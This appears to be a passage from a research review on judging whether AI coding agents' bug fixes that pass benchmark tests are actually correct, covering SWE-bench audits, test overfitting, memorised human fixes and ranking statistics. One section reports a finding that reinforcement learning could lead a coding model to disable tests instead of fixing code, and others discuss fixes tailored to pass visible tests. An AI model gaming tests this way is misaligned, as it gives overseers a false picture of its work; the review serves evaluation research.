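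RGT's reported false alarm rate is 2.3% (6 of 257). This understates how often the method rejects a correct fix that is written differently from the human one, because 160 of the 257 patches had the same code as the human fix and so could not behave differently. Another 10 turned out to be wrong. Six of the remaining 87 correct patches set off an alarm, a rate of 6.9%.

### Added tests that demand the human fix's details

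A false alarm in a study like this affects one patch, but an over-strict test in a benchmark can reject every correct fix that lacks some incidental detail. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests that SWE-ABS added to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that 53 tasks had tests tied to the human fix.

One was pytest-7205. Python has a strict mode that treats the automatic conversion of bytes to text as an error, and pytest crashed in that mode when displaying a test's byte values. The human fix uses a safe display function and limits the output to 42 characters, although the function's usual limit is 240 and the issue doesn't mention a length. One of the added tests required the output to be no longer than 42 characters, so a fix that kept the usual limit would repair the crash but fail that test.

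Yu and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 10.6%, where a false negative is a correct fix that fails. The figure is the share of tasks with over-strict tests (53 of 500), not the share of correct fixes that failed. An over-strict test might reject dozens of correct fixes, or none if every agent made the same choice as the developer. Yu and colleagues don't report how many correct fixes these tests rejected before being corrected.

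Their published totals give some reason to keep looking at these tasks. Even after the corrections, the tests for 45 of the 53 tasks (85%) rejected at least one fix that had previously passed, compared with 206 of the other 447 (46%). The 53 tasks account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections. Some over-strict checks may have survived the corrections, or these issues may be vaguer than most, or the bugs harder to fix completely. Reviewing a sample of the 501 rejected fixes would help distinguish these explanations.

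### Rejecting a fix because the program runs differently

A check that doesn't use a human fix as its reference can also reject correct fixes. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compared how a program runs before and after a patch. The method is usually called PATCH-SIM after its main assumption, which is that a good patch should have little effect on tests that already passed and a larger effect on tests that exposed the bug.

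PATCH-SIM records the sequence of statements that the program executes during each test. If *a* is the sequence before the patch and *b* is the sequence after it, the distance between them is

1 − |LCS(*a*, *b*)| / max(|*a*|, |*b*|)

Here LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest list of statements that occur in the same order in both sequences, with gaps allowed. PATCH-SIM rejects a patch if the distance for any passing test is at least 0.25, or if the largest distance among the passing tests is at least the average distance among the failing ones.

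Suppose a passing test executes statements 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a patch replaces statements 3 and 4 with 6 and 7. The sequences before and after the patch share 1, 2 and 5, so the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, and PATCH-SIM rejects the patch even if the new statements compute the same result as the old ones.

PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches from repair tools and none of the 29 correct ones. But when Xiong and colleagues tried it on 194 patches by developers, it rejected 16 (8.2%). In 10 of the 16, the program behaved almost exactly as before but executed different statements, for example because the developer had switched to another function that does the same job. In the other six, tests that had passed before the patch behaved quite differently after it.

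The perfect record on the 29 correct patches from repair tools is limited evidence, because a method that wrongly rejects 8.2% of correct patches would still accept all 29 about 8% of the time. Rejecting correct patches can also reduce the number of bugs that repair tools fix. Wu and colleagues cite a later study of ten repair tools, which counted the bugs for which a tool's top-ranked patch was correct. Filtering the patches with PATCH-SIM lowered the total across the tools from 176 to 127.

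### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

The developers' own tests can also be too strict, because the developers wrote them to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks from the benchmark. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or the task description for at least 82 tasks (59.4%).

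In 49 of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for pylint-4551 import a function named `get_annotation`, but the issue never mentions that name. A fix that does the same work under another name fails before the tests start. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. The human fix for sympy-18199 resolved three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the benchmark describes only one. The remaining seven had other problems.

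The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Unfair tests cause good fixes to fail, so tasks with unfair tests were more likely to be in this sample. If none of the other 362 tasks had such flaws, the share for the full benchmark would be 16.4% (82 of 500). The true figure could be higher, since nobody audited those 362 tasks in the same way.

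This way of choosing tasks also tends to exclude those with tests weak enough to accept wrong fixes. A model is more likely to pass such tasks every time, and OpenAI left out the tasks that o3 passed consistently. The audit therefore provides little evidence about how often SWE-bench Verified accepts wrong fixes, though it is good evidence that the benchmark rejects correct ones.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and later audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as potentially broken. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, counting 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, which gave a count of 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an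 estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

This audit looked for weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The agent-assisted review found them in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks. In 9.4% of tasks, they were the human reviewers' most common choice for the main problem. Both figures are far below the 64.7% of sampled Pro tasks on which SWE-ABS rejected at least one passing fix.

SWE-ABS counted a task if its new tests rejected at least one fix, fairly or not, while OpenAI's reviewers counted a task only if they judged the tests inadequate enough to break the task. SWE-ABS also sampled only tasks that some agent had passed. OpenAI's figures may be too low, because its filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a wrong fix that passes leaves no such record. The true share of tasks with seriously weak tests could lie anywhere between the two studies' results.

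A model can still pass some broken tasks. The best model on SWE-bench Pro had scored 80.3%, so if about 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes. A model may also infer an unstated requirement from the surrounding code or reproduce a memorized human fix.

### Human fixes that models remember

OpenAI found clear signs of such memories on SWE-bench Verified. The tests for django-14725 require an `edit_only` parameter, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning on this task mentioned that Django may have added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The task was one of 31 that the model solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible.

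OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, over up to 15 turns, to see what they could recall. GPT-5.2 reproduced the human fix for django-11451 when given the task's number and part of its description. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another Django fix from the task number alone, and Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the exact wording of a comment that a human fix had deleted. So all three models had memorised some of the material. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks were affected.

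A memorised fix distorts the comparison because it agrees with the human fix on every input without showing that the model can repair a bug. Suppose a model submits 100 passing fixes, of which 20 are correct fixes it has memorised and 80 are its own. If a quarter of those 80 are wrong, a perfect comparison finds 20 errors and gives an error rate of 20%, but the rate to expect on new bugs is 25%. A model that has memorised more fixes will also have a lower measured error rate than an equally skilled model that has memorised fewer.

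A model that remembers only a small part of the human fix, such as the name `edit_only`, may write the rest of the code itself and pass the tests, while another model's equally good fix fails because it uses a different name. If the human fix contains a mistake, a copy repeats the mistake, and comparing the two can't reveal it.

Removing every exact copy of a human fix from a study would exclude too much. The fix for django-11451 adds a two-line check for a missing username or password, and a programmer who had never seen it could easily write the same two lines. A match is stronger evidence that the model memorized the fix when the fix is long or includes arbitrary details such as the wording of a comment.

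Researchers can avoid most of the problem by using bugs that people fixed after the model's training data ended. But Wu and colleagues point out that newer tasks may differ from older ones in other ways, so a model's lower score on them doesn't by itself show how much memory helped it on the older ones.

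## The kinds of mistakes that comparisons find

Once a test has separated two fixes, a reviewer usually wants to know which edit is responsible. Comparing the fixes line by line doesn't help much, because two programmers can make the same repair in different places and in different code. Wang and colleagues instead compared fixes by how each edit changes the program's behaviour. They did this for the 77 divergent fixes whose correctness they also judged by hand:

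1. They split each fix into separate changes of behaviour, such as handling a new kind of input or computing a value in a new way. Edits that only reorganised the code didn't count.
2. They paired a change in the model fix with one in the human fix if both altered the same behaviour, however different the code looked.
3. If they could pair nothing, they recorded that the fixes had no change in common.
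4. Otherwise, they used the distinguishing tests to work out which change caused the divergence, and noted whether it was in both fixes or only one.

| Source of the divergence | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Both fixes make the change, but in different ways | 36 (46.8%) |
| Only the model fix makes the change | 21 (27.3%) |
| The fixes have no change in common | 16 (20.8%) |
| Only the human fix makes the change | 4 (5.2%) |

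The counts depend partly on how finely the researcher who did the sorting split each fix, so small differences between them mean little.

### Different code for the same repair: sympy-23262

SymPy can turn a formula into Python source code. If the formula contains a tuple, which is a fixed sequence of values, the code has to follow Python's rule that a tuple with one member needs a comma before the closing bracket. `(1,)` is a tuple, while `(1)` is just the number 1. SymPy left the comma out. The human fix ends every tuple with a comma:

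```python
elif isinstance(arg, tuple):
    left, right = "(", ",)"
```

LearnByInteract's fix adds the comma only when the tuple has exactly one member:

```python
if isinstance(arg, tuple) and len(arg) == 1:
    joined += ","
```

| Tuple | Model fix writes | Human fix writes |
|---|---|---|
| One member | `(1,)` | `(1,)` |
| Two members | `(1, 2)` | `(1, 2,)` |
| Empty | `()` | `(,)` |

Both fixes repair the reported bug. Their outputs differ for a tuple with two members, but the difference is harmless because Python reads `(1, 2)` and `(1, 2,)` as the same value. The model fix is better for an empty tuple, because the other fix produces `(,)`, which is not valid Python.

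In the other patterns, either one fix makes a change that the other doesn't, or the two fixes have nothing in common. In matplotlib-22719, both fixes stop a function called `convert` from printing a needless warning when it receives no values, but only the human fix also changes a second function, `update`. In sympy-14711, the model fix makes the extra change, which alters how a function called `_check_vector` handles the number 0. In django-12858, the model fix changes a class called `IsNull`, while the human fix changes the condition under which Django reports an error.

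Of the 21 model fixes with an extra change, 13 handle additional situations, for instance with another safety check, and 8 alter logic that the developer left as it was. Extra changes outnumber missing ones by 21 to 4, and Wang and colleagues conclude that models tend to add changes rather than omit necessary ones. The tests probably exaggerate this tendency because developers wrote them for the human fix. A model fix that lacks one of the human fix's changes will often fail the tests and be excluded from the sample, but few tests check for changes that the developer never considered making.

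### What was wrong with the 22 incorrect fixes

These patterns describe differences, and any of them can be harmless. Wang and colleagues sorted the 22 fixes they judged wrong by a separate scheme:

| Type of error | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Solved the reported problem but broke other behaviour | 11 |
| Fixed only part of the bug | 6 |
| Added an irrelevant change that did harm | 3 |
| Contained a plain coding error | 2 |

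CodeStory's fix for sympy-22714 belongs to the largest group because it let the user create an ordinary point but disabled the check for imaginary coordinates.

One of the partial fixes is LearnByInteract's fix for scikit-learn-14496, which missed part of the faulty code in the clustering tool OPTICS. For some fractional values of `min_samples`, OPTICS now stops with a `ValueError` instead of the original `TypeError`. Other fractions work, and a test that uses one of them will pass.

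In django-15104, the same agent repaired the bug and then added a new one. Django crashed because it tried to delete an entry named `to` from a dictionary that didn't contain one. LearnByInteract's fix deletes the entry only if it exists, which is all the issue needed. But the fix also repeats a neighbouring line:

```python
fields_def.append(deconstruction)
```

This line adds a field's description to a list, so running it twice creates duplicates. The repetition doesn't help fix the crash, and a test that checks only whether the crash is gone won't detect the duplicates. Wang and colleagues therefore separate such cases from the 11 fixes in which the repair itself broke something.

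CodeStory's fix for sympy-20801 has a simple coding error. It tries to catch an exception called `SympifyError`, but the code never defines that name. Python looks up the name only when the code inside the `try` block raises an error, so the fix runs normally until then.

Wang and colleagues attribute 8 of the 22 errors to extra changes and suggest that reviewers treat such changes as a warning sign. If all eight are among the 21 fixes that diverged because of an extra change, 38% of those 21 were wrong, compared with 25% of the other 56. The sample is so small that this gap could easily be due to chance. The advice is still sensible, because an edit that the issue doesn't call for gives a reviewer more to check for no clear benefit.

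### A hundred fixes that stronger tests rejected

Yu and colleagues sorted 100 of the model fixes that passed the original tests of SWE-bench Verified but failed the tests added by SWE-ABS. Two of the researchers classified each fix independently and then discussed their disagreements. They attributed 47 failures to wrong logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, 7 to a value of the wrong type, 6 to a mishandled boundary case such as an empty input, 1 to a count that was off by one, and 4 to other problems.

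One example of wrong logic is django-16527, which concerns the "Save as new" button in Django's administration pages. The button stores a copy of an object, so it should appear for people who have permission to add objects, but Django was checking for permission to change them. The human fix checks for permission to add objects instead. A fix by the agent Moatless Tools, running Claude 4 Sonnet, requires both permissions, so someone who may add objects but not change them still can't see the button.

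This would more naturally count as a partial fix in Wang and colleagues' scheme, because it gives the right result for some users and the wrong one for others. A similar problem arises with sphinx-8265, a bug that makes the documentation tool Sphinx print Python code with unnecessary brackets. An agent by Sonar, running Claude 4.5 Sonnet, removed the brackets from every tuple used as an index. That correctly turns `A[(1, 2)]` into `A[1, 2]`, but it also turns `A[()]` into `A[]`, which is invalid. Yu and colleagues call this a boundary error. Wang and colleagues would probably say that the fix broke other behaviour, since Sphinx printed `A[()]` correctly before.

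The example of a wrong type is django-10973, which involves a numeric password. It is undecided whether that fix is wrong, so the errors in the sample may include some acceptable fixes.

Yu and colleagues also argue that models have largely mastered surface-level correctness, because wrong types, boundary errors and off-by-one errors make up only 14% of the sample. The sample can't support that conclusion, because every fix in it had already passed the benchmark's tests, and simple slips are the kind of mistake that tests are most likely to catch.

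### Errors in fixes that mostly failed

*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) includes the fixes that failed. The study gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 Java bugs from the Defects4J collection. Each model received the functions the developers had changed, along with some tests, and had one attempt without tools. Besides writing a repair, it also had to do one of three other tasks, such as predicting which lines the tests would run.

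The researchers examined 812 of the repairs and found a "repair hallucination" in 72.7%, their broad term for any repair that fails to compile, fails a test or departs from what the developer's fix was meant to do. Only 16.38% of these faulty repairs had passed every test.

Adding up the published counts gives 590 faulty repairs, which fall mainly into four groups:

- 271 (46%) changed code that wasn't the cause of the bug.
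- 109 (18%) changed relevant code but took the wrong approach.
- 90 (15%) didn't compile, usually because they referred to something that didn't exist.
- 52 (9%) made only some of the necessary changes.

The largest group is surprisingly large, since the models didn't have to search the project for the right functions. Even within a function that needed changing, they often edited the wrong part. The fixes that treated only the symptoms of security holes involve a similar mistake, but in those cases the model usually had to search the whole program.

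Repairs that passed the tests were harder to judge. The annotators compared them with the developer's patch to decide whether they carried out the same intention. One example is a bug in cloning a series of data for a chart. The developer rewrote the cloning method so that it copies the underlying list, while Claude kept the old method and added a special case for an empty series, the input that had caused the crash. Claude's version looks like a narrow repair aimed at one test. But the paper doesn't give an input on which the two versions behave differently, and without one, the verdict depends on reading the code.

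### Why the three sets of percentages don't match

| | Wang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes classified | 22 judged wrong, from 77 that diverged | 100 rejected by added tests | 590 judged faulty, from 812 repairs |
| Language | Python | Python | Java |
| Test results | All passed the benchmark's tests, but 11 failed the project's full suite | All passed the benchmark's tests | About one in six passed the developers' tests |
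| Most common type | Broke other behaviour (50%) | Wrong logic (47%) | Changed the wrong code (46%) |
| Partial or incomplete fixes | 27% | 35% | 9% |

The most common type of error makes up about half of each sample, but this is a coincidence because the studies classify errors differently. Wang and colleagues classify them mainly by their effect on the user, Yu and colleagues by what is wrong with the code, and Cai and colleagues by where the repair departs from the developer's. A fix that edits the wrong condition and breaks a second feature can therefore have three labels: broken other behaviour, wrong logic and wrong code changed. METR's maintainers used a fourth scheme, which had a category for code quality.

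Partial fixes are the only type of mistake counted in all three studies. The two Python figures are compatible, because Wang and colleagues' 27% is based on only 22 fixes and has a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 48%. The lower Java figure comes from a sample in which most repairs failed outright, and a model that edits the wrong place doesn't produce even a partial fix.

Wu and colleagues keep results from different sets of patches separate for reasons like these, and averaging the columns of this table would be meaningless. The two Python studies do support a narrower claim: wrong fixes that pass the benchmark's tests often handle the case in the bug report but mishandle a related one.

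### When a model checks a fix with its own tests

An agent working on a new bug has no developer-written test for it, so it often writes one from the bug report. If the agent misunderstands the report, its test may contain the same misunderstanding as its fix. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a fix passes such a test and then fails the benchmark's own tests, which the agent never saw.

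*Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) used TDD-Bench Verified, which contains 449 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. According to the paper, the benchmark's makers left out the other 51 because the developers' tests ran none of the changed code or didn't go from failing to passing. For each task, a system called Agentless wrote a fix and another called e-Otter++ wrote a test, both using the same model. If the fix failed the test, the model received the results and revised either the fix or the test, up to 15 times.

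| Model | Failed the held-back tests, before refinement | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 of 229 (21.8%) | 64 of 251 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 176 (33.0%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) |

The totals count the fixes that passed the model-written test. Refinement added 22 fixes to each model's total, but most of these were wrong, as 14 of Claude's and 13 of GPT-4o's failed the held-back tests.

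Refinement may still have done more good than harm. The added fixes all came from tasks on which the model's initial fix and test disagreed, and those tasks were probably harder than the rest. With Claude, refinement led to a net gain of five solved tasks, counting the two that it broke. But a pass on the model's own test became a less reliable sign of a correct fix. Both models are old, and current ones may do better.

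In django-12308, one of the failures, the model's revised fix passed the model's own test but broke a case that the test didn't cover. Django's administration pages displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, as `{'foo': 'bar'}`, when they should have used JSON's double quotation marks. The model's test checked exactly this example. Its revised fix converts the value to JSON and, if the conversion fails, shows the placeholder that Django uses for an empty field. The developers' test includes a value that has no JSON equivalent, which Django should continue to display in Python's notation. With the model's fix, an administrator would see an empty field instead of data that Django used to display.

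Ahmed and colleagues didn't separate wrong fixes that passed because a test was correct but too narrow from those that passed because the test itself was wrong. Cai and colleagues' study offers limited evidence on this, because one of its tasks was to write extra tests along with a repair. Among 185 faulty tests, 13 checked for correct behavior but were too narrow to expose the model's own faulty repair. Another 9 passed on the model's repair and failed on the developer's, so the test and the model's repair shared a mistake. Neither problem was clearly more common.

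Tests from developers can mislead a model in the same way if they are too narrow. In Chandramohan, Jancic and colleagues' *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (2025), an older model, Llama 3.1, had to repair a Java function that turns text into a number. The function should return one type of number if the text has a decimal point and another if it doesn't. The relevant test checked only 4.5, and the model's repair always returned the decimal type. The model had also written a formal specification of the function, which contained the same error.

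Ahmed and colleagues hid the test from the model during refinement and told it only whether the fix had passed. If models overfit mainly by tailoring code to a test they can read, this should have helped. When Claude couldn't see the test, 13 of its 18 newly passing fixes were still wrong, compared with 14 of 22 when it could. When other debugging information was removed as well, 8 of 14 were wrong. The samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but there is no sign of a large one.

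Even a perfect test for the reported bug wouldn't prevent every error. When the researchers gave the models the developers' tests for the bug, 13 of the 223 Claude fixes that passed them broke tests of existing behaviour, as did 22 of GPT-4o's 194.

### Does training on tests cause these mistakes?

Developers often train coding models by reinforcement learning, rewarding each fix that passes its tests. A model trained this way could learn to do whatever the tests check and neglect the rest. Yu and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the incomplete fixes they found, but they didn't test it. Ahmed and colleagues' experiment can't test it either, because they didn't train any models.

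The nearest direct evidence concerns a cruder behaviour. Ahmed and colleagues cite a finding by Baker and colleagues that reinforcement learning on coding tasks could lead a model to disable tests instead of improving the code. This shows that rewarding a model for passing tests can teach it to exploit them, but a model can overlook an empty tuple even when it is trying to solve the problem.

To test properly whether weak rewards cause these errors, researchers would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, rewarding one copy with the projects' ordinary tests and the other with much stronger ones. They would then compare how many of each copy's passing fixes failed a third set of tests that neither had trained on. If weak rewards are the cause, the copy trained on ordinary tests should do clearly worse. Comparing old models with new ones is a poor substitute because they differ in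 far more than their rewards.

Until someone reports a result like that, the training explanation is a plausible hypothesis. Training can't be the only cause of overfitting to tests, because GenProg did it without any such training, and people do it too.

### Human programmers make them too

Smith and colleagues had the students' own fixes for the 998 buggy programs in their study, so they could check whether people overfit too. The students were taking an introductory course in C. Each time they submitted a program, they learned how many of the instructor's tests it had passed, but not what the tests were, and their grade depended on that number. The researchers then ran the students' programs on a separate set of tests, generated to cover every branch of a reference solution.

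Many of the students' fixes failed some of these tests. The median student fix did slightly better than the median fix from either repair tool, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The students' fixes also varied more in quality than the tools' did.

People therefore overfit too, but this comparison is weak evidence about how today's models compare with professional developers. The programs were 13 to 24 lines long, the students were beginners, and the tools predate language models. The students also worked for a reward much like the one in the training hypothesis, and the study can't separate the effect of that reward from that of inexperience.

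Comparing model fixes with human ones doesn't answer the question for professionals either, because it treats the human fix as the standard. A fairer test would collect several developers' independent fixes for the same bug and check them the same way as the models' fixes. Some would surely fail. The human fix for sympy-23262, which turns an empty tuple into `(,)`, contains almost the same mistake as the model fix for sphinx-8265, which turns `A[()]` into `A[]`. Both fixes use a rule that works for ordinary tuples and don't account for the empty one.

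## From individual comparisons to error rates and rankings

Published rates of fixes that pass their tests but turn out to have a problem include 7.8%, 19.8% and 28.4%. These rates count different things in different sets of fixes, so averaging them would be misleading.

| Rate | Fixes | What the rate counts | Who wrote the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | 68 of 877 | Failed one of the project's own tests | Three agents from 2024 |
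| 29.6% | 260 of 877 | Diverged from the human fix on a PatchDiff test | The same three agents |
| 19.8% | 2,184 of 11,041 | Failed a test that SWE-ABS added | The top 30 agents at the end of 2025 |
| 28.4% | 94 of 331 | Diverged from the human fix on an input FEAgent suggested | One agent running GPT-OSS-120B |

The first two rows describe the same 877 fixes, but the second rate is almost four times the first. A divergence or a SWE-ABS rejection isn't necessarily an error, so averaging the column wouldn't estimate any agent's error rate.

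A share of passing fixes is also different from a share of tasks. The share of tasks equals the share of passing fixes multiplied by the proportion of tasks that the agents passed. The 30 agents tested with SWE-ABS had passed 73.6% of their tasks, so losing 19.8% of those passes lowered their scores by 0.198 × 73.6 = 14.6 percentage points.

It isn't always clear whether a paper reports errors as a share of all tasks or of the passing fixes. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an adversarial auditor wrote tests that pass with the human fix and fail with the agent's. The paper reports that these tests overturned 26.8% of the passing fixes, but it gets the figure by subtracting one pass rate from another. If both rates are shares of all tasks, the difference is 26.8 percentage points. For an agent that had passed 75% of tasks, that would mean the auditor overturned about 36% of the passing fixes.

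### How 22 wrong fixes became an estimate of 11%

Wang and colleagues came closer to a true error rate because they judged a sample of PatchDiff's divergences by hand, with 22 verdicts of wrong, 4 of correct and 51 of uncertain. They extended the result to all 877 fixes in three steps:

1. If 22 of every 77 divergent fixes are wrong, then about 74 of the 260 are wrong (260 × 22/77).
2. Another 23 fixes failed the developers' tests although PatchDiff had found no divergence in them, which brings the total to 97.
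3. Dividing 97 by 877 gives about 11%.

This calculation treats all 51 uncertain fixes as correct. If they were all wrong, the number of wrong fixes would rise to 73 of 77, and the same steps would give about 270 wrong fixes, or 31%. The true figure is probably closer to 11%, since most of the uncertain cases depended on a detail that the issue didn't specify. But the estimate would reach 20% if just 23 of the 51 were wrong.

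The true figure could be higher than even 31%. Wu and colleagues point out that 594 of the 877 fixes were flagged by neither the developers' tests nor PatchDiff, and nobody judged those by hand. The estimate assumes that all 594 are correct. If 5% of them were wrong, there would be about 30 more incorrect fixes, and either figure would rise by 3.4 points.

Sampling error matters less than the "uncertain" verdicts. Wang and colleagues give a margin of error of 9.39 percentage points at 95% confidence for their sample of 77. That puts the share of divergent fixes that are wrong between 19% and 38%, and the final estimate between 8% and 14%. Checking all 260 divergent fixes would remove this margin, but if two thirds of the verdicts were still "uncertain", the gap between 11% and 31% would remain.

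The sample also contained slightly too few fixes that failed the developers' tests: 11 of 77, compared with 45 of the full 260. It is more accurate to count those 45 directly and use the sample only for the other 215 divergent fixes. Of the 66 sampled fixes in that group, 11 were wrong, which suggests about 36 wrong fixes among the 215. The total is 45 + 36 + 23 = 104, or just under 12%.

These errors inflate the agents' scores by 6.2 points according to the paper's abstract and 6.4 according to its body. The body's figure follows from the method, since the agents' average score was 58.5% and 11% of that is 6.4 points. The abstract's figure would correspond to about 93 wrong fixes instead of 97. This difference matters much less than the uncertain cases, which would raise the inflation to 18 points if all of them were wrong.

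### Comparing two methods when some verdicts are missing

People often use these benchmarks to find out which of two repair methods is better, which may not require knowing either method's exact error rate. Nafis proposes calculating the smallest and largest possible difference between the two methods, called the decision interval, by allowing every unjudged patch to be either right or wrong. If the interval lies entirely above or below zero, the comparison is decided, because no verdicts on the unjudged patches could change the winner. If it includes zero, the comparison is open.

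Suppose methods A and B each choose one patch per bug from the same collection of candidates. For each patch *c*, let *y* be 1 if the patch is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Its weight *d* is the probability that A chooses it minus the probability that B does, divided by the number of bugs. The difference between the two success rates is the sum of *d* × *y* over all the patches. Its limits are:

lowest = Σ *dy* (judged patches) + Σ min(0, *d*) (unjudged patches)
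highest = Σ *dy* (judged patches) + Σ max(0, *d*) (unjudged patches)

The value is lowest if the unjudged patches that A favours are all wrong and those that B favours are all right, and highest if the reverse is true. A patch that both methods choose has a weight of zero, so its verdict doesn't affect either value.

Nafis illustrates this with four bugs:

| Bug | A's patch | B's patch |
|---|---|---|
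| 1 | Correct | Wrong |
| 2 | Same patch as B | Same patch as A |
| 3 | Unjudged (*a*) | Wrong |
| 4 | Wrong | Unjudged (*b*) |

A wins on bug 1, and bug 2 has no effect. If *a* and *b* are each 1 for a correct patch and 0 for a wrong one, the difference is

(1 + *a* − *b*) / 4

The difference is 0 if only *b* is correct and 2/4 if only *a* is correct. All other pairs of verdicts give values within this range, so the interval runs from 0 to +50 percentage points. The comparison is open because the two may be tied, although B can't be ahead.

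### Why more testing sometimes cannot help

Tests can show that a patch is wrong, but not that it is right. In the example, a test that *b* fails would narrow the interval to between +25 and +50 and decide the comparison for A. A test that *a* fails would leave the interval between 0 and +25 and the comparison undecided, so *b* is worth testing first.

Without bug 1, the difference is (*a* − *b*) / 3, and no amount of testing can show that either A or B is better. If tests prove both patches wrong, the result is a tie. To show that A is better, someone would have to establish both that *a* is correct and that *b* is wrong.

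Nafis proves a general version of this. Each new failure narrows the interval towards the difference we would get if every unjudged patch were wrong. If that difference is zero, testing can never show which method is better. This happens, for instance, when both methods choose the human fix whenever it is among the candidates and no other patch has been judged correct.

Evidence that a patch is right has to come from elsewhere, such as a human review or a proof. In *SWE-Proof*, some agents received a formal specification of what the fix had to do. Checking their passing fixes afterwards lowered the pass rate by 0.9 points on average, compared with 17.8 points for agents given a structured but informal specification. A proof shows only that the code meets the specification, so someone still has to check that the specification is right.

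### How added evidence decided 16 comparisons

Nafis applied the method to 55,466 candidate patches for 488 Java bugs in Defects4J. The study compared 16 ways of choosing a patch against a selector trained on records of which models had produced each candidate and how they had ranked it. Only 3.9% of the candidates had no verdict, and the existing verdicts were enough to show that the selector did better in 12 of the 16 comparisons.

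The other four comparisons were against the selector's closest competitors. Researchers often count unjudged patches as wrong, and under that rule the selector would have won three more comparisons, by 1.0, 1.8 and 3.1 points, and tied one. The decision intervals for all four included zero, so the archive didn't support those wins.

Nafis then reran old candidates, generated new tests, had two people review 44 groups of patches, and reran copies of the human fix that the archive had recorded as failing. These steps decided the remaining four comparisons in the selector's favor. One of the four had looked like a tie, with a difference of zero when every unjudged patch was counted as wrong. The test campaigns couldn't settle that comparison in 34.7 hours of computing time, but rerunning the copies settled it in 0.8 hours because it could show that some patches were correct.

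The first 12 of the 16 results are more secure than the last four. At least 29 existing verdicts would have to be wrong to put any of the first 12 in doubt, compared with between two and nine for each of the last four.

The interval also doesn't include sampling error, because it describes one fixed set of bugs and patches. A decided comparison shows which method did better on those bugs but doesn't guarantee that it will do better on others. On two other collections, the same selector lost to the simple rule of choosing the patch that the most models had produced.

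### Applying the same reasoning to agents

An agent's ordinary SWE-bench score counts a fix as correct if no test has rejected it. Nafis points out that finding new, valid failures can therefore only lower the score. Some agents may lose more fixes than others, which is how SWE-ABS changed the order of the leaderboard.

In PatchDiff's results, LearnByInteract had 278 passing fixes and OpenHands had 246 after the full rerun of developer tests, but 81 of LearnByInteract's and 60 of OpenHands's diverged from the human fix. If all 81 were wrong and all 60 were right, OpenHands would lead by 49 tasks; if the reverse were true, LearnByInteract would lead by 92. LearnByInteract's lead could therefore be anywhere from −9.8 to +18.4 percentage points, even if every fix that didn't diverge is correct. The hand-checked sample settled only 15 divergent fixes across all three agents, too few to decide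 the comparison.

Those extremes are unlikely, however. If the same share *r* of each agent's divergent fixes is wrong, LearnByInteract leads by 32 − 21*r* tasks, which is always at least 11. So LearnByInteract probably did solve more of these tasks, but this conclusion assumes that the two agents' divergent fixes are wrong at similar rates.

### Small gaps between leading agents

A ranking can also be unreliable when every verdict is right, because another set of tasks might have favoured a different agent. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined this using the published results of 134 entries on SWE-bench Verified. The top two each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so their order depended only on the remaining 164.

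Neighbouring entries in the top 30 were compared using McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one agent solved and the other didn't, and checks whether they split more unevenly than chance would explain. Neighbouring entries typically differed on 61 tasks, but their totals differed by only one. To be significant at the 5% level, the 61 tasks would have to split about 39 to 22, a gap of 17 tasks or 3.4 points. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs came close to a significant difference.

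That doesn't mean all 30 agents are equally good. Of the 435 possible pairs, 194 differed significantly before correcting for the number of comparisons, and 41 did after. A higher rank is therefore some evidence of a better agent, but only when the gap is large.

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, reached a similar conclusion about the top ten. Huang found a stable winner in 5 of the 45 pairs when giving each project equal weight and ignoring leads of less than two points. A stricter correction for making 45 comparisons at once left none. Huang also found that changing the judge can change the winner. On AgentRewardBench, another benchmark for agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when experts judged, but GPT-4o ranked first when GPT-4o-mini did.

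These scores measure a model together with the software around it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was used in nine agents, which solved between 168 and 317 tasks each. An error rate measured with one agent may not apply to the same model in another.

### What happens to code after projects merge it

Researchers can also compare models with people by following the code that projects accept. These field studies cover real work and its consequences, but the people and the agents have usually worked on different tasks, so the studies lack the pairing that makes benchmark comparisons informative.

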